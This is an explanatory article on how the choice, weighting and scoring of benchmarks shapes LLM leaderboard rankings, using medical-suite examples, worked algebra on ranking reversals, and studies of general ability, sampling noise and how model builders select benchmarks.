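# How the choice of benchmarks shapes LLM leaderboards, and what domain experts can add

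## What is benchmark selection bias in an LLM leaderboard?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. There are far more LLMs than any buyer could try out. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) catalogues 288 from 25 organisations between January 2022 and June 2026. People who have to pick one, such as a hospital's IT staff, often start from a leaderboard.

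A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. MedQA, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. A benchmark suite is a collection of benchmarks that are run and reported together. Because a suite gives each model several scores, the leaderboard's operator must also choose an aggregation rule, which combines them into the single score used for ranking.

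Benchmark selection bias is a distortion of an LLM leaderboard's ranking, or of what the ranking seems to show, caused by the choice of benchmarks. Even with the same models and flawless grading, using different benchmarks can change the ranking.

### A small example

Suppose three models take three medical benchmarks. The scores are fictional and out of 100.

| Model | Exam questions | Summaries of notes | Drug doses | Mean score | Win rate |
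|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 71 | 61 | 74 | 0.83 |
| B | 88 | 70 | 76 | 78 | 0.67 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 58 | 66 | 0.00 |

A model's mean score is the plain average of its results. Its win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models, across benchmarks, that it wins. Model A beats both rivals on exam questions and on summaries, but beats only C on doses, so it wins five of its six comparisons. B wins four. A therefore ranks first by win rate, but B ranks first by mean score, because the mean reflects the size of each lead and B's 15-point lead over A on doses outweighs A's leads of two points and one point on the other benchmarks.

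Without the dose benchmark, A's mean is 80.5 and B's is 79, and A leads under both rules. An operator who omitted that benchmark for an innocent reason, such as difficulty licensing the data, would still have changed the winner under the mean.

Both rules are in use. The testing company Artificial Analysis describes a weighted mean in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), an open suite of 30 medical benchmarks, uses a weighted win rate because its benchmarks do not all share a metric. A mean needs comparable units, so Artificial Analysis has to convert the result of one evaluation, an Elo rating, which is computed from head-to-head contests as in chess. The company subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1, using constants that somebody had to choose. A win rate avoids this conversion but ignores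 how large each win is, and a model's win rate can change merely because other models join or leave the leaderboard.

### The claim and its support

In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Sayed and Schuldt (2025) list "benchmark selection bias" among the problems of current leaderboards. They argue that the choice of benchmarks can be subjective, so leaderboards may misrepresent how practical and useful certain benchmarks are for real applications, especially in medicine. They conclude that subject experts need to be continuously involved.

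Sayed and Schuldt devote little more than two sentences to benchmark selection bias, in a paper that otherwise surveys medical leaderboards and proposes a procedure for picking a model. They do not measure how much a different choice of benchmarks would change a ranking, or test whether expert participation helps. The one work they cite in support, *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021), coined the near-synonym "task selection bias" and did not study medical leaderboards. The claim that experts would reduce the bias also needs its own argument, since a panel of physicians makes subjective choices too. Their statement is best read as a plausible hypothesis, and the evidence for or against it has to come from other work.

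### Where selection enters

The choice of a suite is the visible part. Selection happens at five points, some of them long before a leaderboard exists.

1. Which tasks anyone has turned into a benchmark. An operator who does not build new tests can only draw on those that exist. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* sorts 452 benchmarks by the kind of work they test, using 41 work activities. Processing information and solving problems have the densest coverage. Physical and managerial activities have no public benchmark at all. Where benchmarks do exist, they are often some distance from the job: Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In medicine, convenience explains part of this. Deborah Raji, who studies AI evaluation at the University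 of California, Berkeley, told Science News, in *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, that medical exams are "just the most available medical tests out there".

2. Which benchmarks the leaderboard includes. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) collected 416 candidate benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 recent models. The current index at Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations. The company also runs HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written grading criteria, but reports it separately, so a model can get much better at HealthBench without moving in the index. Warner and colleagues admitted only datasets that anyone can use without credentials or a data-use agreement. They did it so that others could reproduce the results, which is a good reason, and it kept out benchmarks built on MIMIC, a large collection of hospital records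 with restricted access. Abundance does not guarantee variety, either: *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes a research field that cycles around a small number of datasets and keeps reusing them.

3. Which items each benchmark contains. Any benchmark is a sample from a much larger set of questions its makers could have asked. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from whatever datasets were readily accessible, and a larger share did so for some of them. The reviewers' example is AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates sit without a calculator. Its authors pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score there would not predict how it copes with large numbers. Operators select items as well. For a physics benchmark named CritPt, Artificial Analysis counts only 40 of the 70 problems, having dropped the 30 that seven leading models solved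 on every attempt. That makes sense if the aim is to separate the leaders. It also means that the performance of seven particular models helped to decide what the test contains.

4. What weight each benchmark gets. Leaving a benchmark out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, and a very small weight comes close to that. In the fictional example, B leads on the mean when doses count for a third of the total; cut that to 5%, split the rest evenly, and A is back in front. Real weights vary this much. Artificial Analysis gives one evaluation of office work 15% of its index and another 5%. Warner and colleagues weight each benchmark by the logarithm of its number of items. Their largest has 12,800 questions and one of their smallest has 100, and the larger therefore counts about twice as much, where a weight in proportion to size would make it count 128 times as much. Epoch AI, a research institute,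 gives more weight in its capabilities index to the benchmarks that carry the most signal about a model's general ability. Nor do the weights stay put: Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June that it had upgraded three evaluations, removed one and reweighted its index toward agentic work, meaning tasks in which a model acts over many steps with software tools.

5. Which results reach the public. Some rankings rely on scores that developers report themselves, and developers do not report everything. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 gave no scores for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, or for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Those happen to be the tests on which Indian models show their strongest results. One likely reason is saturation: top models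 score so high on both that the tests no longer separate them. The same paper warns that a developer may also omit a score for reasons of cost or strategy, and a blank cell looks the same in either case.

### Other things that distort a leaderboard

Selection bias is different from contamination, which is the presence of test items in a model's training data. Contamination inflates a model's score even on a well-chosen benchmark. A private test set can prevent contamination but still measure the wrong thing.

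Sampling noise is the chance variation that comes from testing on a limited number of items. Adding more items of the same kind reduces this noise but does not change selection bias. Readers often cannot judge how large the noise is, since only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Vote-based leaderboards have no fixed test questions. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few developers could privately test many model variants on the site and publish only the best result; Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. This is gaming by the developers, although withholding the other scores is also selective publication.

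### Wrong order and wrong tasks

Selection can do two kinds of harm, and Sayed and Schuldt run them together.

Benchmark selection bias can put models in the wrong order, meaning that a better-balanced set of tests of the same work would rank them differently. The suite from Warner and colleagues shows how this could happen. It has separate rankings for tasks with checkable answers and for open-ended tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable tasks but eighth of twelve on the open-ended ones, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led. A leaderboard operator who ran only one type of task would have named a different winner depending on the type. The tasks may not account for the whole gap, though, because language models graded the open-ended answers, and the usual panel included GPT-5 mini, which is also an OpenAI model.

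Some evidence suggests that such reversals are uncommon. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, two benchmarks with different labels often agreed about as well as two with the same label, so replacing a knowledge test with a reasoning test may leave the broad order largely unchanged. But the models ranged from very small to very large, and agreement across that range is weak evidence that benchmarks would agree on the top five. The gap between the leading models is shrinking, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so small changes in the choice of benchmarks are most likely to matter at the top. In the study by Desai, Truong and colleagues, safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly even when they shared a label, so the choice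 of test probably matters more for safety.

A leaderboard can also do harm by ranking models correctly on tasks that matter little to the user. For example, a hospital may want a model to summarise clinical notes, while the leaderboard ranks models, quite accurately, on exam questions. Better statistics or more exam questions will not help the hospital. This mismatch was common in the medical research that Science News describes. Most studies of medical LLMs tested medical knowledge, very few tested writing prescriptions or summarising conversations, and only 5% used real patient data.

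Anyone with the table of scores can check whether the ranking is fragile by dropping benchmarks and recomputing it, which takes no medical training. But the table doesn't show which tasks nobody tested, so someone who knows the work has to notice what is missing. The case for domain experts (people with professional training and working experience in the field, such as practising clinicians) looks strongest here.

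### Construct validity and predictive validity

Researchers borrow two terms from psychology and the social sciences to discuss whether a test is the right one. The first, construct validity, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Clinical reasoning is a construct. Suppose a benchmark meant to test clinical reasoning asks for diagnoses. If a model can score well by recalling which symptoms textbooks pair with which disease, the benchmark largely measures memory, and its construct validity is low.

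Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts performance in real use. To check whether exam scores predict the quality of discharge summaries, a hospital could have several models with known exam scores draft summaries for the same patients. Clinicians would then count the errors to see whether the models with higher scores made fewer. An exam could be a valid measure of medical knowledge and still not predict the quality of summaries. Raji says in Science News that even for real doctors, multiple-choice questions "are not indicative of their actual performance".

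Operators tend to choose benchmarks by their labels, so weak construct validity leads directly to selection bias. One way to check a label is to test whether the benchmark ranks models more like other benchmarks for the same construct than like benchmarks for different constructs. Desai and colleagues applied this test to BBQ, a social bias benchmark, and found that its accuracy ranking resembled the rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. An operator who adds BBQ accuracy to balance a reasoning-heavy suite may therefore be giving reasoning even more weight.

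Evidence that models with high benchmark scores also do well on tasks of practical relevance is harder to find. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) reports that few benchmarks come with such evidence or with a substantive justification for their choice of tasks.

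## How much does a ranking change when the benchmarks change?

How much a ranking changes depends mostly on how close the models are. Changing the benchmarks rarely lifts a weak model above a much stronger one, but it often reorders models with similar overall scores, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing among.

### When a change of weights reverses an order

A leaderboard that ranks by mean score computes a weighted sum. Let s_mb be the score of model m on benchmark b, and w_b the weight of that benchmark. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. A model's overall score is the sum of w_b × s_mb over all benchmarks, so model A outranks model B when

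Σ w_b (s_Ab − s_Bb) > 0

Each term is A's lead over B on one benchmark, multiplied by that benchmark's weight. If A does at least as well as B on every benchmark, no term is negative and no set of weights can put B ahead. If each model beats the other on at least one benchmark, either can be put ahead by placing all the weight on a benchmark it wins. Choosing which benchmarks to include is also a choice of weights, because an omitted benchmark has a weight of zero.

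With two benchmarks, or two groups of them, if model A leads model B by p on the first and trails by q on the second, their order flips when the weight on the second passes p/(p + q). The same algebra works for a weighted win rate if s_mb is model m's win rate on benchmark b.

Almost any two closely matched models will swap places under some weighting of the benchmarks, so a reversal is a weak finding by itself. If two models are equally good and their results on nine benchmarks are unrelated, like nine coin tosses, the chance that one of them wins all nine is 1 in 256. Otherwise, each model wins at least one benchmark and will rank first if that benchmark gets enough weight, though the weighting needed is perhaps absurd. A reversal matters if it happens under weights that a sensible operator might choose.

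### Three models on a medical suite

On the verifiable tasks in Medmarks, those with checkable answers, Warner and colleagues give Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 win rates of 0.6628, 0.6395 and 0.6236. On the suite's open-ended tasks the same models have 0.4713, 0.6244 and 0.6389, which is the reverse order. Mixing the two rankings in different proportions gives these results:

| Weight of open-ended tasks | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Leader |
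|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.663 | 0.640 | 0.624 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| 10% | 0.644 | 0.638 | 0.625 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| 30% | 0.605 | 0.635 | 0.628 | GPT-5.1 |
| 50% | 0.567 | 0.632 | 0.631 | GPT-5.1 |
| 60% | 0.548 | 0.630 | 0.633 | GPT-5.2 |
| 100% | 0.471 | 0.624 | 0.639 | GPT-5.2 |

Gemini leads GPT-5.1 by 0.0233 on verifiable tasks but trails it by 0.1531 on open-ended ones, so GPT-5.1 takes the lead when open-ended tasks carry more than about 13% of the weight (0.0233/(0.0233 + 0.1531)). GPT-5.1 leads GPT-5.2 by 0.0159 on verifiable tasks but trails it by 0.0145 on open-ended ones, so GPT-5.2 takes the lead when the open-ended weight exceeds about 52%.

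The weights near these turning points are all plausible. Thirteen of the suite's 30 benchmarks are open-ended, so weighting every benchmark equally would give the open-ended group 43%. Weighting by the logarithm of the number of items, as the suite does within each ranking, would give it about 40%, and weighting in proportion to the number of items would give it about 20%. GPT-5.1 leads under all three rules, although it comes first in neither of the published rankings. A hospital that mainly wants help with writing could reasonably give the open-ended group 60%, and would then pick GPT-5.2. Somebody who looked only at the verifiable tasks would pick Gemini, which drops to fifth place, behind two open-weight models, when the two groups count equally.

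The mixture is only an illustration, because the two sets of win rates are not directly comparable. The verifiable rates compare 71 configurations of 61 models, many of them small, while the open-ended rates compare 12 models. Language models also judged the open-ended answers but not the verifiable ones. A proper combined ranking would need the same models on both groups of tasks, and its turning points could be different.

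### The SuperGLUE experiment

In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani and colleagues tested whether the choice of tasks can determine which model ranks first. They used the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks. For each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks, they ranked the models by their mean score.

Six models came first in at least one of the 70 rankings, and the top three places had almost 60 different orders. The paper reports similar results for a suite of 19 image tasks, so the effect was not limited to language.

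Two features of the experiment made reversals easy to produce. Many of the models were variants of one design that differed in details such as the activation function, a small mathematical step inside the network, so their scores were probably close. The count also treats every change of order as a disagreement, however small the difference in scores, so some of the 60 orders probably reflect chance. The experiment shows that the choice of benchmarks can determine how similar models rank, but not how often that choice matters on a leaderboard whose models differ more.

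### The objection from general ability

Many researchers would reply that selection matters little in practice, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. Epoch AI compared the rankings on 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and only a little lower, 0.68, for benchmarks from different categories. Based on such results, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability.

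Other studies use factor analysis or principal component analysis, which look for a few hidden quantities that can account for many observed scores. If a single quantity accounted for all the variation among models, knowing a model's value for it would be enough to predict the model's score on every benchmark, and it would hardly matter which benchmarks a leaderboard used.

In three studies, a single factor explained most of the variance in models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks. In cybersecurity, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) tested 10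 models on 23 tasks, and the first component accounted for 95%. In a battery of human intelligence tests, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60%.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains less of the variance, about half. This may be partly because its benchmarks are more varied and include tests of video understanding, computer use and game playing. The first component is still much larger than any other.

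So good evidence supports the objection. An operator who swaps one general reasoning test for another will mostly measure the same thing again.

### Why close models escape the objection

A dominant general factor is compatible with a very unstable order at the top. To see why, suppose that each score, once the benchmark's difficulty is taken out, is the model's general ability g_m plus a remainder e_mb specific to that model on that benchmark. A's lead over B in the weighted sum is then

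(g_A − g_B) + Σ w_b (e_Ab − e_Bb)

The weights affect the remainders but not the difference in general ability. If A is far more able than B, no reasonable choice of benchmarks will reverse their order. If the two are about equally able, their order depends on the remainders, so whoever sets the weights determines which ranks higher.

The share of variance that a factor explains depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points across all models and the remainders have a standard deviation of 5 points. General ability then explains 20²/(20² + 5²), or 94%, of the variance. If the sample includes only the leading models, and their general ability has a standard deviation of 3 points, the share falls to 3²/(3² + 5²), or 26%, with the same benchmarks and remainders. The first share is higher because that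 sample includes both weak and strong models.

Real samples do have this wide range. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test. A wide range of model sizes has the same effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns analysed results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and concluded that the dominant factor appears to be a stand-in for model size. Such a factor separates small models from large ones but does little to distinguish two large ones.

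*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the effect of narrowing the range, comparing more than 50 benchmarks using results up to January 2024. Two benchmarks often agreed well across a wide range of models but poorly across a few top-ranked ones. Models with neighbouring ranks gave lower agreement than the same number of models drawn at random, and the top three were "almost never in agreement". The models are now old, but the pattern follows from the arithmetic above, and there is no obvious reason for it to have disappeared.

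More recently, Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on. Krakauer reads the fall as a sign that models have begun to specialise, but acknowledges that the later group has only four models, too few to confirm this. Saturation could also produce such a fall, because when every model scores above 90%, little variation is left for a general factor to explain.

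The typical rank correlation between two benchmarks in Epoch AI's comparison is 0.73. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, two benchmarks with that correlation would put about 77% of model pairs in the same order and nearly one pair in four in the opposite order.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) also compared rankings across benchmarks, using 61 open models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks ordered about 76% of pairs the same way on average. The paper calls this agreement modest, while Epoch AI calls its almost identical result a high degree of agreement.

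Two of the 24 benchmarks consist of medical exam questions, one set from India and the other from Spain. Their rankings agreed with each other at 0.62, slightly less than they agreed with the rankings on general science questions (0.67). So for these small models, rankings by medical exam questions were hardly different in kind from rankings by science questions. This supports the general-ability objection, but only for exams. It also means that an operator who adds a second medical exam to a suite of general tests gets little new information about the models' medical ability.

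A model's rank is fragile when other models have similar scores, whether or not it is near the top. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe answers, using several benchmarks and scoring methods. The six most stable models barely moved. The unstable ones were in the middle of the table, and the three whose ranks varied most had all received extra training for a particular field. One of them, the medical model Meditron3, moved across six positions, and a finance model moved across nine. A hospital might well shortlist a specialised model like these, but a ranking from any single safety benchmark would be a poor guide to its safety.

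### Tasks unlike the usual ones

The correlations above all come from benchmarks that have been run on many models. Whether they extend to other tasks depends on why the general factor exists, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want them all and developers work on them all.

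Today's benchmark tables would look much the same in both worlds. The worlds would differ on a task that developers have not worked on, where a general ranking would still hold in the deep world but might not in the contingent one.

Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent view in the second component of its data. Models that score high on this component are good at agentic tasks and comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. But the component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not treat it as strong evidence.

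*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds that a single factor fits the benchmarks it examined, but that some benchmarks remain correlated after that factor is removed. The remaining correlation is positive between two tests with mathematical content. It is negative between a test of common sense and a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, so the relative weight of those two tests would affect how models of equal general ability rank.

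*RehearsalBench* (2026) is a rare direct test of how well model rankings predict accuracy on a task far from the usual benchmarks. The task is to predict what happens when somebody changes a company. The paper compared several ways of ranking models with the models' accuracy on changes that real companies had made. LMArena, the vote-based leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, put only 60% of model pairs in the right order, where chance would give 50%. Ranking the models by price got 67% right. A benchmark built for the task had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the results on real changes.

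The comparison with LMArena covers only 11 models, and the researchers added it after seeing their data. Several models in the middle of the table had nearly equal scores on the real changes, so their true order is uncertain. LMArena also reflects what visitors like, and an index built from many benchmarks might have done better. Still, the gap between the general ranking and the purpose-built one is large, as one would expect if general rankings lose much of their value on unfamiliar work.

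### Disagreements that do not come from the tasks

When two benchmarks rank models differently, the cause is often something other than the skills they test, such as how they score answers. In the cybersecurity study, one component accounted for 95% of the variance, yet Berriche and colleagues found two pairs of very similar tasks whose rankings agreed only weakly (Kendall's tau of 0.29 and 0.24). Most of the disagreement came from scoring rules. One benchmark gave partial credit where its counterpart gave all or nothing, and the benchmarks also differed in how they treated alternative names for the same attacker.

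Technical settings can matter even more. One of the cybersecurity benchmarks was set to end a model's output at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so its output ended before it gave an answer. Fixing the setting raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the settings across all eight benchmarks, nine of the 10 models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) reports that one model scored 31% under one configuration and 89% under another on the same questions.

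Zhang and colleagues suspected that rankings also disagree because some models have seen more material resembling a given test. To check, they trained every model on each benchmark's practice set before testing it. Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put 88% of model pairs in the same order on average. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and for the two medical exams it went from 0.62 to 0.80. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from unequal preparation rather than lasting differences in what the models could learn to do.

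This weakens the argument that benchmark selection biases judgments about which model has more potential. It matters less to a hospital that will use a model as delivered, because the hospital is also buying the model's preparation for the hospital's tasks. A benchmark for which the models were prepared differently can still rank the wrong model first.

### The mix of questions inside a benchmark

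A single benchmark's score is also a weighted sum, usually with equal weight on each question, so the earlier algebra applies here too. If two models have equal accuracy but get different questions right, changing the mix of questions can put either one ahead.

Rankings usually change when the benchmarks do. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test with about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines. Even among models with more than 60% accuracy, any two gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted questions by subject and ranked open models separately on each subject. The median model's best and worst ranks were five positions apart. Changing the proportion of law to biology questions, for example, can therefore change the ranking even if nobody adds or removes a benchmark.

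### Chance

Sampling noise, the luck of which questions a benchmark contains, is enough to explain some changes in ranking. Selection bias can also make two models swap places, so the leaderboard alone doesn't show whether noise or bias caused the swap.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much luck affects rankings on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. Two of the 173 models tied for first place, each with a score of 79.2%. The researchers drew thousands of random samples from the 500 tasks, ranked all the models on each sample, and recorded how often each model took each place. The two leaders had a 30.5% and a 29.0% chance of coming first, and the third-place model had a 26.4% chance. Grouping models whose plausible ranks overlapped put 13 models in the top tier.

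The top score is also likely to be too high. The best of many noisy results tends to be a lucky one, an effect known as the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues estimate that it added 0.9 percentage points to the leaders' scores. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The problem is common across benchmarks, with more than one model in the leading tier on 12 of the 14 that Xu and colleagues examined.

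*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines how often the model in first place is truly the best. In simulations matched to data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the first-place model was the best between 0% and 58% of the time. To be 95% sure of including the best model, a reader would have to keep between 8 and 35 candidates.

Leaderboards are still useful despite these results. SWE-bench Verified, for example, narrows the field from 173 models to a leading tier of 13. But within that tier, the published order is weak evidence that one model is better than another, even at the benchmark's own tasks.

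Adding tasks would reduce the inflation of the top score, but only with the square root of their number, so halving it would take four times as many tasks. Small medical benchmarks have far too few. M-ARC, which is part of Medmarks, has 100 questions, and when Warner and colleagues shuffled the order of the answer options, Grok 4's score varied by 11 percentage points between runs, compared with two when the order was fixed.

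Chance also affects how far the two turning points in the Medmarks example can be trusted. The win rates of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 differ by only about 1.5 percentage points on either group of tasks. Gaps that small could easily be due to chance, so the switch between the two models at 52% is not very reliable. Gemini trails GPT-5.1 by 15 points on the open-ended tasks. Chance is a much less likely explanation for that gap, although the choice of graders may account for part of it.

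## Who decides which benchmarks count, and what shapes their choice?

Three groups choose most of the benchmarks. Model developers decide which results to include in a release announcement, independent leaderboard operators decide which tests to run on everyone's models, and researchers often reuse benchmarks from earlier papers. Their motives differ, but all three prefer tests that are easy to obtain, run and grade, so the rankings leave out a lot of real work.

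### What model builders report

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) studies the announcements of 139 models that 11 prominent builders released in 2025. Seven of the builders are American or European and four are Chinese. The researchers recorded by hand all 231 benchmarks that the announcements mentioned and sorted them by what each benchmark's creators say it measures, because builders describe the same benchmark in different ways.

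The builders had few benchmarks in common. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one builder's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, the tenth most common in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. A buyer looking at two announcements may therefore find few scores to compare.

Companies also write many of the tests. Among the benchmarks' authors, 43.9% work in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares are 49.3% and 33.0%. In 36 cases, a builder tested its own model on a benchmark it had wholly or partly created.

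Mathematics dominates the most popular benchmarks, though somewhat less than the count suggests. Baack and colleagues class 10 of the top 15 as tests of mathematics. (The 41.7% they report for mathematics is its share of all category labels, and one benchmark can have several.) The ten include broad exams such as MMLU, as well as GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions that the paper's breakdown divides among chemistry, physics and biology. Four of the 15 are purely mathematical, compared with three for coding and none for medicine. Medical questions do appear in the broad exams, and make up 11.5% of the questions in the five general-knowledge tests that the researchers examined closely, slightly more than mathematics does.

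In this study, one author assigned all the categories and the other two reviewed them, so the share of mathematics depends on that author's judgement, though the 63.2% and 38.5% figures don't. The researchers also left out model cards, the technical documents in which builders usually report safety tests. They found no benchmark for bias or for resistance to malicious prompts in the announcements, but builders may well have run such tests and published the results elsewhere.

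### Storytelling or different products?

Baack and colleagues conclude that builders use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices", choosing and describing them to suit a story of progress and a market position.

The lack of overlap is weak evidence of storytelling, because it could also result from differences between the products. The sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, and developers would not test a speech model on AIME. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025, so announcements from early in the year could not have used many of them. The 63.2% is also a share of benchmarks, not of mentions, so it is compatible with a shared core of tests, and 74.5% of announcements did include at least one of the five most popular general-knowledge tests.

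The labels that builders give benchmarks are better evidence. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, but builders presented it as a coding test in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. Some called it a test of reasoning, which is defensible. But xAI changed the benchmark's label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases, and a difference between products doesn't easily explain that change.

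Builders also seem fairly untroubled by criticism of a test. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published literature contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions. More than 60% of the sample's mentions of HLE came after that report. Marketing could explain this, but so could habit, or the expectation that every leading model will have an HLE score.

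Settling the matter would require comparing the results that builders published with those they left out, and Baack and colleagues had no access to the unpublished results. Singh and colleagues uncovered private testing on Chatbot Arena, which shows that some builders do hold back weaker scores, but not how often they do so with ordinary benchmarks. Either way, a builder's own table is a poor basis for comparing models.

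### The Open LLM Leaderboard

An independent operator removes one source of bias by running the same tests on every model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, started the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 after its staff failed to reproduce other developers' published scores. In June 2024, the company replaced all the leaderboard's benchmarks.

The announcement, Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, gives three reasons. Models had reached the human baseline on several tests, including MMLU. Some developers had trained their models on data that included two other tests, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA. There were also errors. MMLU had wrong answers, and the software for GSM8K treated a colon as the end of a model's output, which cut off wordy models. Some models that had scored 0 on GSM8K for this reason did fairly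 well on the harder mathematics test that replaced it.

The new suite had six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, the hardest problems from MATH, long puzzles such as murder mysteries (MuSR), instructions about format (IFEval) and a mixture of 23 difficult tasks (BBH). Hugging Face wanted high-quality tests that had reliable metrics, had no known contamination and measured skills "interesting for the community", but its criteria did not include resemblance to people's jobs.

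The company also rescaled the scores so that random guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (raw score − chance) / (100 − chance)

On a test with four options, such as GPQA, random guessing scores 25, and rescaling turns each raw point above that into 1.33 points. A point above chance becomes 1.11 on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, and stays at 1 on an open-answer test. Rescaling therefore changed the tests' relative weights in the average. In Hugging Face's example, model A scores 0 on an open-answer test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the raw average, 26 to 25. After rescaling, B leads 5 to 2 if results below chance count as 0.

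The second version lasted nine months. Hugging Face stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025, when the suite had results for 4,576 models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the creators considered the leaderboard obsolete because its six benchmarks did not test the reasoning and agentic abilities that newer models had gained. In a post on the company's site, burtenshaw welcomed the prospect of many community leaderboards sharing the work, "rather than leaning on a single company". One user replied that the leaderboard had needed only new datasets every few months.

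### A current composite index

Artificial Analysis does change its datasets every few months. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, current in November 2026, gives each of four categories a quarter of the weight:

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Task | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 tasks from simulated business projects | LLM judges |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 workflows across business apps | Automatic checks |
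| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 tasks based on long documents | LLM judge with a rubric |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 changes to open-source software | Automatic tests and an LLM judge |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 tasks on a computer's command line | Automatic tests |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 scientific tasks on the command line | Automatic tests |
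| Science | CritPt | 10% | 40 physics problems | Automatic grading server |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 factual questions | LLM judge |
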